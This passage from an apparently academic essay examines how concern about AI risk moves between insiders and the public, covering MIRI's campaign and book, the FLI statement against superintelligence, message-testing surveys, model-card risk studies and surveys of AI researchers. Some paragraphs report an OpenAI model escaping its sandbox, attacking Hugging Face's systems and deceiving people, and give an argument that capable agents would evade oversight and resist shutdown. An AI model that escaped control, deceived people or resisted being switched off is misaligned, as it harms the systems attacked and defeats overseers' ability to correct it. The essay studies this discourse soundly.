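Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They call this determinism and think it narrows the choices governments consider. But nearly every claims-maker talks this way. A campaigner who says people will die unless the state lowers the speed limit is trying to change the future and doesn't think it is fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that only DAIR makes refusal central, although MIRI's off switch would be a much larger refusal to build.

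The three texts may not represent their camps well either. MIRI's was two years newer than the letters and goes much further than both, proposing an international halt rather than a six-month pause in training. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot. They also leave open whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, which is what the two accounts of AI risk disagree about.

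Other scholars group the people in this debate differently. Bareis and colleagues say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev present Andreessen as an opponent who regards such worries as harmful. His manifesto fits the second description. Bristow and colleagues think that even the split between safety and ethics is largely a stereotype, because people on both sides distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules. Winfield's complaint about the moderators' pay would place him with DAIR in most accounts of the debate, yet he signed a letter drafted by people who feared losing control of civilisation.

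## The campaign for public opinion in 2024 and 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which asks governments for an off switch in its manifesto, spent most of its first two decades talking to researchers and potential researchers. In January 2024 it announced that it would now prioritize persuading policymakers and the public. Its staff explained the change at length, leaving an unusually full record of how a vernacular concern became a publicity campaign.

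### Why MIRI turned to the public

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One was that the research had not worked. His colleague Nate Soares had written in 2020 that the programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and Bourgon now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some of his colleagues had expected.

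The other reason was that outsiders had started to listen. In March 2023 TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their p(doom).

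MIRI had been worried about AI since about 2003, but the media coverage in 2023 convinced it that publicity was worth trying. Hilgartner and Bosk described this kind of feedback between arenas. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

### New readers, new words, new staff

In May 2024, MIRI published a strategy by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. The aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Her main audience was policymakers and their staff. Next came the advisers they consult, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. She did not expect to win over most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think MIRI needed to. The plan therefore combined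 insider claims-making with publicity, which was mainly meant to get the public to put pressure on politicians.

Duleba also asked readers who already knew the arguments to raise the subject with friends and family. She wrote that many such people had "largely kept silent" over the years or talked only to other insiders, which is a good description of the vernacular concern she was trying to end.

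The wording changed with the audience. Bourgon had written for readers already familiar with the risk. Duleba wanted politicians to understand that misaligned machines smarter than people would kill everyone, "including their children". She rejected advice to be more diplomatic and said MIRI wanted to shatter the Overton window, not shift it.

One of the people she hired to write this way was Mitchell Howe, who had taught high school English for nineteen years. In MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, he listed the rules he had to follow, including no euphemisms, no arguments the staff thought weak, and no asking for more or less than MIRI wanted. He and the rest of the team struggled to write for people who would not work through dense passages full of precise terms, and he feared that lively prose would make readers suspect a sales pitch.

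The communications team grew from two members at the start of 2024 to about seven by the end of 2025, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. Howe admits in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some of the team were disappointed by how little they published in the first year. Colleagues who had argued with specialists for years and new writers who were used to ordinary audiences often doubted each other's approaches. He also says that journalists asked for fewer interviews in 2024 than in 2023. MIRI was hiring people to spread the warning while demand for it fell, as the vernacular account would predict.

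### The argument over mass outreach

One member of MIRI's staff dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's update. This person thought that MIRI was best at research, and that technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public. The dissenter also wanted regulation but preferred to seek it as an insider.

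Most of the effective altruists who commented on the update were pleased, but a few were not. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research. Another warned that movements that grow by seeking converts usually drift from their original purpose and adopt the irrational habits of the society around them. Commenters also disagreed about Yudkowsky's TIME article. One found its tone unprofessional, while another, from the Existential Risk Observatory, said the group's tests of the article's effect on readers had produced fairly good results.

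Duleba accepted in advance that nuance would be lost. She planned a short book for general readers and a separate online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

Polarisation is harder to plan for. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a camp of incrementalists who think that a moderate, cautious approach maintains good relations with universities, industry and government. A blunt campaign could damage those relations and give opponents something to organise against. In 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, published a post titled "Don't build an AI safety movement".

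An older objection, which has some merit, is that warning about a very powerful technology also advertises it, and so speeds up the race to build it. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the following year. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by getting many people interested in it. But by 2024 ChatGPT had drawn far more attention to AI than any warning could, so a public campaign risked much less by adding to it.

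Duleba favoured bluntness for three reasons. Lawmaking involves trade-offs, and she expected politicians to compromise any bill meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless, unless those voting on it understood what was at stake. She also said that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public, and she thought somebody should state the position in full. Finally, she believed that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions.

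Alexander points out that the incrementalists and MIRI both sincerely believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. That belief about public relations is convenient for each side, and they cannot both be right about the same audience.

### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. According to *MIRI Comms is hiring*, the communications team organised its work that year around the launch. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover list, though MIRI gives no sales figure. MIRI (2025) also reports that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views, and that endorsements came from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and Donald Trump's former adviser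 Steve Bannon. Journalists either strongly recommended the book or dismissed it.

A place on the New York Times bestseller list is weaker evidence of public interest than it looks, because an organised community can push a book up the list by preordering it. Publishers normally expect preorders to help a book in its first week. The month before publication, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity posted *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a forum for effective altruists. In the LessWrong discussion *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, one reader asked what the ranking meant when the book had so few reviews on Amazon. The views are better evidence of reach, though they do not show whether anyone was persuaded. MIRI also says that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but nobody outside those conversations can check this.

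The campaign had mixed results for the speakers. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned, but donors were generous. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the organisation raised $3.4 million in December 2025, the most in its history, although it had hoped for $6 million. Early in 2026 it received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving. About 350 people gave in December, 195 of them for the first time. Although the campaign was aimed at the general public, the 155 who had given before provided 62 per cent of the money.

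MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research in 2026. The research figure included most of its work on treaties and regulation, leaving little for the technical research that had once been its main activity.

### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, released a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. The pause letter had called for a six-month pause. The new statement had no time limit and added public consent as a condition. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

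Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists many of the signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had supported earlier warnings, signed alongside Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, who had both held senior posts in American national security. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, which Castanet attributes to an attempt by the institute to appeal to Trump's supporters. This was one response to the fear of polarisation. The list was deliberately broad and extended well beyond AI experts.

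As before, the number of signatures did not show which risks the signers were worried about. The statement's preamble mentioned economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, explaining why he had signed, objected to products already on sale, asking whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements.

The coalition kept widening. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute joined teachers' and actors' unions, Christian organisations and parents' groups in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). By September there were efforts in both Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence by law, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The campaigner Andrea Miotti presents the October statement as part of the growing momentum behind such bans. But he also says, in *Superintelligent AI is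 an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that his organisation, ControlAI, had spent months showing a draft bill to congressional offices, so private lobbying may have contributed as much to that momentum as the statement's famous signatories.

### Which messages move people

In the two days before the October statement came out, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, to test whether warnings of extinction move the public at all. All four come from campaigning and communication. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to mobilise the public about AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They know the field, but they also have a professional interest in finding that messages need careful design.

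They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

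Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did well almost regardless of how the researchers phrased them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

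Trippenbach and colleagues state that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their own breakdown it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one message in every set of four has to lose, even if all four would have moved the respondent a little. The survey recorded no action such as signing a petition, and because it lasted only two days, it could not measure lasting mobilisation. Jobs were the winning theme, and people in focus groups cared a great deal about them, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

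Trippenbach and colleagues based their claim that extinction warnings had produced no lasting mobilisation partly on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but were very low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and its connection with a chatbot. They concede that search data are a rough guide. Someone who has just listened to a three-hour interview with Yudkowsky has little reason to search for "AI extinction".

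They offer three psychological explanations. People protect themselves from reminders of their own death by dismissing them, an idea known as terror management theory. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with what they can relate to their own lives, and they cannot relate to a takeover by machines.

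The survey tested none of these explanations, as the paper acknowledges. The first also conflicts with the survey's own evidence. A teenager's suicide is a reminder of death, yet it produced the interest in regulation that the extinction warnings had not. Both results are better explained by the warnings' lack of anything familiar to relate to, since any parent can imagine losing a child. This explanation also fits the paper's suggestion that people in AI safety, including those who ran the survey, are unusual in being able to hear about mortal danger and stay effective. That would explain why a message that recruited a few hundred forum members failed to recruit the public.

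They advise campaigning on jobs and children and seeking remedies that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls. In Best's terms, the campaigners would give the public one set of grounds while also having another in mind. They published the plan openly. Howe's rules for MIRI forbid such a campaign, because writers must ask for what they want and give their real reasons.

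Some later evidence is more favourable to MIRI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent, with the largest shift among people who had known least about the subject. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their median estimate was already 50 per cent before it began, so they were not typical of the general public. The result suggests that the argument can persuade people who hear it at length, though most of the public will only ever hear a sentence or two of it.

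### Adding an example

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July the groups supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script argued for worrying by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which suggests that executives cannot frighten the public at will.

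Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives in its script with an incident from that July, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a sizeable effect and made future catastrophe seem plausible. But it gives no scores or group sizes, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Even so, the incident provided a typical case, which earlier warnings about AI had lacked.

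The difference between such a script and a forum post is easiest to see with a single worry, that an AI system will escape human control. A LessWrong member might write:

> If labs keep training agents on longer tasks with current methods, we can't verify what goals they end up with, and most goals give a capable agent an instrumental reason to evade oversight. I'd put maybe 25% on a permanent loss of control. That depends a lot on takeoff speed, and I could easily be off by a factor of two.

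A campaigner who followed the order of points that Engagious recommends might say:

> AI is already threatening jobs and hurting kids. This summer an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, hacked another company and deceived people along the way. Next time it could be a catastrophe. Every AI company should be required to have a kill switch.

The public version has gained a real event, a named company, a victim and a demand that a legislator could vote for. It starts with jobs and children because Engagious wanted to establish credibility on familiar problems before introducing the unfamiliar risk that machines will escape control, although job losses are not evidence of that risk.

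The probability and the speaker's doubts about it are missing. Instrumental convergence, the forum member's reason for expecting the behaviour to recur, is missing too. Without that reason, the July incident could be a one-off fault, and a listener cannot judge how far it supports a prediction of catastrophe.

The remedy has also changed. The forum member's argument implies that a sufficiently capable system would resist being switched off, so a kill switch might fail in exactly the case that worries forum members. MIRI's "off switch" is instead a legal and technical system that would let governments halt AI development before anyone builds such a machine. Someone who hears only the public version could support the kill switch, see Congress pass it, and reasonably conclude that the problem was solved.

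## What developers write down as risk

Most people who build or check AI systems deal with risk as part of their job, not as campaigners. They may have to give a regulator a test result or deal with dust in a picture that causes a model to make a mistake. Journalists seldom cover this work, but developers record some of it in model cards.

### Half a million model cards

A model card is a document in which developers describe what their published model does, how well it performs, and which uses they advise against. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, partly so that developers would report whether a model worked worse for some groups of people than for others. Many cards are on Hugging Face, a website where large companies and hobbyists upload models for others to download.

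In July 2024, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards then on the site for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, had one. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the default template's request for risk information unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, described any risks.

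GPT-4o then picked out each risk and rewrote it as a short phrase, such as "Underperforms on non-English languages". Its results matched those of human readers on 90 per cent of a sample of 50 cards. The extraction produced 37,401 mentions, most of them copies, probably because developers who adapt someone else's model often reuse its card. After the researchers removed the copies and merged similar entries, partly by hand, 2,863 distinct risks remained.

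They sorted the risks into seven categories and compared them with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 classifications by researchers and industry. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm that has already happened, and held 869 incidents in January 2025.

| Category | Developers' model cards | MIT Risk Repository | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
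| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | about 40% with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The 40 per cent is what the other five categories leave over.)

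Four-fifths of what developers wrote was about bias or ways their model fails. Some entries were specific, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) or "biases toward anime female characters". Others, such as "makes mistakes", could apply to any model.

Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot because it hardly appears in model cards but accounts for over a fifth of recorded incidents, most of them fraud and manipulation. One developer of a text-to-video model did write that it "outputs realistic faces", which could be a warning about fraud or an advertisement.

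The percentages are a poor measure of how much each group worries. A card covers one model, while a classification is supposed to be complete, so its compilers include rare risks as readily as common ones. The incident database depends on what newspapers chose to cover. Rao and colleagues say they counted copied text in this comparison, so a single paragraph about bias could count hundreds of times. However, the percentages they give for developers are the same as those for the distinct risks.

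One subcategory, "AI pursuing its own goals", comes close to the worry people discuss on LessWrong, and it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the developers' mentions and less than 1 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues took their snapshot more than a year after the open letters of 2023, yet the headlines about extinction had left almost no trace in what developers wrote about their own models. This counts against the publicity account, at least for this group, and it does not support the vernacular account either, if that account is meant to cover everyone who builds AI.

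### What an empty section means

A developer who writes nothing about risk may have no concerns, no incentive to report them, or no suitable place to put them.

Rao and colleagues report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17 per cent in October 2022 to 14 per cent in July 2024. Their counts imply that the share with something written in that section fell much more steeply, from about 13 per cent to 2 per cent. This is probably because the site filled up with adapted models whose makers saw little reason to document them. Lack of concern is the simplest explanation for leaving out risks, and it may be right for many small models, but it explains the decline badly because AI risk became famous during the same period.

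Developers have little to gain from writing a risk section in a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how thorough its card was. Safety wording depended mainly on who had published the model, which suggests that it follows house rules rather than users' demands. Much of it was generic, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested this.

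*Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards had something on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the sample is small and has no unpopular cards for comparison, so it cannot show that popularity made the difference. The paper also used a keyword check, which cannot show whether the content is any good. In a review of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that developers often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

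Newer figures are several times higher than 2 per cent but harder to trust. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and the machine-readable inventories of their parts. It reports a safety risk assessment for 9.8 per cent, technical limitations for 16.7 per cent, and a statement of intended use for none. Other researchers have found plenty of statements of intended use, so the paper's software probably missed much of what developers wrote.

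The developers of the 52,983 blank templates had a heading and left it empty, so the lack of a heading can't explain why they wrote nothing. The headings are also fairly broad. According to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), the section on ethical considerations should cover the likelihood and severity of potential harms, and developers who don't know the risks should note that they considered them. But each card covers only one model, so a developer who fears that AI will end badly has no reason to say so on the card of a program that sorts restaurant reviews.

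Headings may also affect what developers do write. The preprint of *The AI Model Risk Catalog* includes the instructions given to GPT-4o, which call the relevant part of the card the "Risks, Bias and Limitations section". Bias and limitations are also the two subjects developers mention most. The instructions told GPT-4o to rewrite each risk for a broad public, so the catalogue shows what developers mentioned but often not their wording.

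### Risk as ordinary work

Some practitioners who worry about AI risk prefer not to have their concerns written down. Interviewers in a small 2024 study found that people who work on AI often talk candidly about risk among themselves but rarely on the record. Many partners in the interviewers' research project declined to take part. A medical device company agreed only after the interviewers signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the company had to approve what they reported.

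Five people did talk, for about five hours in total. Three worked for the device company, one was a security specialist who studied machine learning in cars, and one was a policy expert who had worked for the UK regulator of medical devices. The interviewers said they were interested in risk and let the participants decide what to talk about, which gives better evidence of what people think about than a form with headings does. Nobody mentions human extinction in the published extracts.

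The security specialist described a braking system with around 20 sensors, each using machine learning, yet the safety engineers who had to sign it off told him, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle". He also explained that someone could make a car with automatic emergency braking stop by flashing headlights at its sensors. The company's research director described software that could answer "I don't know" and pass a medical image to a person. Some customers disliked this because they had to look at one image in ten.

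The former regulator's problem was how to classify automated medical devices. The rules hardly mention automation, so they do not clearly separate a machine that recommends a treatment from one that starts it unless a doctor objects.

Two of the company's precautions resemble what campaigners want for far more powerful systems. Its project manager said that a medical device is not allowed to keep learning after approval, because nobody could check why it had changed its answers. She called this a "huge, huge, potential risk". The company therefore stops the learning at a fixed point. Its devices also have a laser cut-off on a separate circuit board that the software cannot reach. Forum members would reply that such an off switch works only because the software is too limited to look for a way around it.

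The study takes its framework from Harold Garfinkel and Michael Lynch, sociologists who studied how people reason in their everyday work. It applies their approach to AI by asking what practitioners know about risk from doing their jobs. Its criticism of official risk frameworks draws partly on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in *Risk Society* (1986) that industrial societies increasingly have to manage hazards of their own making, some of which nobody can calculate. The interviewers take from him the idea that official frameworks make a new technology seem tolerable and legitimate, whether or not they make it safe. They count the "alleged existential threat" of AI among the problems that frameworks make tolerable. The same criticism could apply to the frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

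The interviewers take from Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, the idea that experts who write official rules ignore what people learn from everyday work. This idea fits less well here because the farmers had no official standing, while a research director and a former regulator have a good deal. The interviewers also say that, as far as they know, no existing framework covers the risks they collected. Yet their participants describe regulators who prevent devices from learning after approval, and who let one company sell its software only for use with the camera it had tested.

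Five interviews can show that a kind of risk exists but not how common it is. Cars and medical devices are also among the most heavily regulated products, which probably explains why these five people talked about certificates and approval. A programmer at a chatbot start-up might rarely think about either.

### Problems at the bench

Academic laboratories have fewer regulators to satisfy, and a problem there is usually something that does not work yet. For *Pixels and Weights* (2025), Isak Engdahl, a sociologist at Lund University, spent time in laboratories where researchers teach computers to interpret images.

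One team wanted to let users type "find the red chair" and see the chair light up in a three-dimensional model of a room. The researchers combined a program that rebuilds scenes from photographs with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. But CLIP's description of a coffee cup seen close up was quite different from its description of the whole table, so its answers depended on distance. The team worked around this by analysing each image at several scales, which one member called "brute force".

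Engdahl calls this joining of mismatched parts "pipeline welding", and found that it took up much of the researchers' effort. They also spent a lot of effort working out what a finished model was doing, since nobody can read this from the millions of numbers inside it. They watched graphs, changed a setting and ran the model again. One researcher told him that experiments help you understand "the behavior of the black box, but not necessarily why it works".

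The 2023 pause letter gave the fact that not even the builders understand their systems as a reason to stop. Researchers in the lab who made nearly the same observation took it as grounds for another experiment. Lower stakes explain some of the difference, because a model that misplaces a chair can do little harm.

The researchers had heard the wider argument about AI. Engdahl describes the dispute between "doomers" and optimists as part of the setting they worked in, and one scientist compared the current effort on AI to the Manhattan Project. Catastrophe is absent from Engdahl's account of their daily work, but this proves very little, because he was studying how people build models rather than what they fear, and he deliberately left governance aside.

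### Two insider vocabularies

"Vernacular concern" thus covers at least two groups. The community around LessWrong and its support network worries mainly about catastrophe, while a much larger workforce worries mainly about faults, bias and compliance. Both work out their worries in technical language, mostly without trying to persuade the public.

The main difference is whether anyone can recover from a failure. The device company's data scientist pointed out that missing a slow disease may matter less than expected, because the patient will come back and the next test may catch it. People who think this way can agree on an acceptable error rate, measure the actual rate and reduce it. LessWrong members worry about a failure that leaves nobody to correct it, so they argue about probabilities and how fast AI might improve.

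Some people belong to both groups. An alignment researcher can publish a model on Hugging Face and fill in its model card. Many signatories of the pause letter also talked like members of the workforce when interviewers asked why they had signed.

The security specialist came closest to joining the two vocabularies. He described an attacker confusing the machine learning in a car, so that the control system can no longer determine the state of the brakes. Stopping the car is a sensible response, but if 40 million cars stopped within an hour, the result would be a disaster that no engineer had tested for. He said he did not know how to deal with that. His example resembles Nigel Shadbolt's 2015 warning about stupid programs used on a large scale.

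Engineers' concern about risk clearly does not depend on newspapers, since they would have to test brakes even if no journalist had ever written about AI. But this does not show that they have long feared extinction. Anyone who claims that the people who build AI worry about its risks has to specify which risks, and surveys with explicit questions about extinction can show whether it is one of them better than any number of model cards.

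## What AI researchers and the public say in surveys

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 per cent named existential risk. That December, a research group called AI Impacts asked a similar population how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can see a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

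### An open question

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues recruited respondents through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted in its four main AI sections between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of the 165,226 authors. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4 per cent of those invited, and 77 per cent of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

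Of these, 3,718 answered the open question. The team read the answers and gave each one up to three labels from a list of 51. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer labeling answers as the main coder, after the team tried software and found it unhelpful.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
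| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |

More researchers worried about exaggerated claims about AI than about AI killing everyone. Karanam points out that the group worried about alignment and control was larger, but only by about 20 people. The biggest cluster of concerns was about how people use AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

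That comparison sets four labels against one. The worry that LessWrong members would recognise is also spread over several labels: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Together they come to at most 12 per cent, since one answer could have more than one label. Some of these answers, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI", are too vague to be good evidence of that worry. Even so, 12 per cent is a fairer figure to compare with the quarter who worried about use, though it is still only about half as large.

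About half of the researchers surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the team left undefined, was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed, and 2 per cent wrote about hype, compared with 10 per cent of those who disagreed.

O'Donovan and colleagues contrast their 3 per cent with the prominence of existential risk in media and policy. The contrast with the press is smaller than they suggest, because the news articles that Allaham and colleagues studied also discussed misinformation and jobs far more than extinction.

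### Asking for a number

AI Impacts, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first three surveys used nearly identical questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

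In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for this wording in 2023. In 2024 the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

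These estimates include extinction as well as outcomes in which everyone survives but under the permanent control of machines. The mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in an earlier edition of the surveys led by Katja Grace and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the questions invite speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen. Grace replied that it matters what most AI researchers think. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because doing so treats respondents as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are.

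Answers to another part of the same survey partly support the critics. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it will be possible to automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the medians were more than 69 years apart in the 2023 edition. In 2024 they were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098. If a change of wording can move the date by half a century, the 10 per cent estimate for catastrophe is best read as "not negligible".

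### How one person can give both answers

A researcher who works on image recognition might be almost certain that fake videos will disrupt elections within a few years. She might also think it more likely than not that AI will put some of her friends out of work, and put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent.

The UCL team asks respondents for the one thing that worries them most, while AI Impacts asks them for the probability of extinction. The same person could honestly answer "fake videos" to the first question and "5 per cent" to the second. If a thousand people gave those two answers, the UCL team would report that nobody named existential risk, and AI Impacts would report a median of 5 per cent.

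In her open answer, she may have named fake videos because they are closest in time, because she understands them best, or because she could do something about them. She wasn't weighing likelihood against harm, because otherwise she would have named extinction, even though fake videos are more likely. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

She may also have had no figure for extinction until someone asked for one. Van Erven's objection is strongest here, because asking a question can create the opinion it is meant to measure. But a researcher who found the idea absurd could have written zero, and half of the respondents wrote 10 or more.

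The two surveys agree more closely when AI Impacts asks about concern instead of probability. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of its respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77 per cent thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent of powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL survey also ranked misinformation well above runaway machines, but its figure for runaway machines was only 3 per cent. The gap arises because the UCL team asked for one concern, while AI Impacts respondents could be concerned about everything on the list.

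AI researchers are too large a group to share a single worry. Many take human extinction seriously when someone raises it, but few raise it themselves. A minority of the profession consider it their main worry.

### The researchers these surveys miss

Neither survey covers the leading AI companies well. AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably under-represented in its sample, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it recruits from. Karanam found the same 3 per cent in industry as in universities, but counted any firm whose staff write papers as "industry".

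For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Twenty-five people interviewed about this subject can't represent the profession, but the split suggests that a survey of company researchers would give different results from a survey of academics.

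Both large surveys are also old. The researchers who answered in 2024 had not seen the systems of 2026, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In AI Impacts' 2024 edition, 34 per cent said faster development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent said slower, and 29 per cent said the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers may have changed their minds, but "frontier AI" is narrower than AI in general, and a researcher can want to stop the largest models while wanting everything else to go faster.

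### Where experts and publics differ

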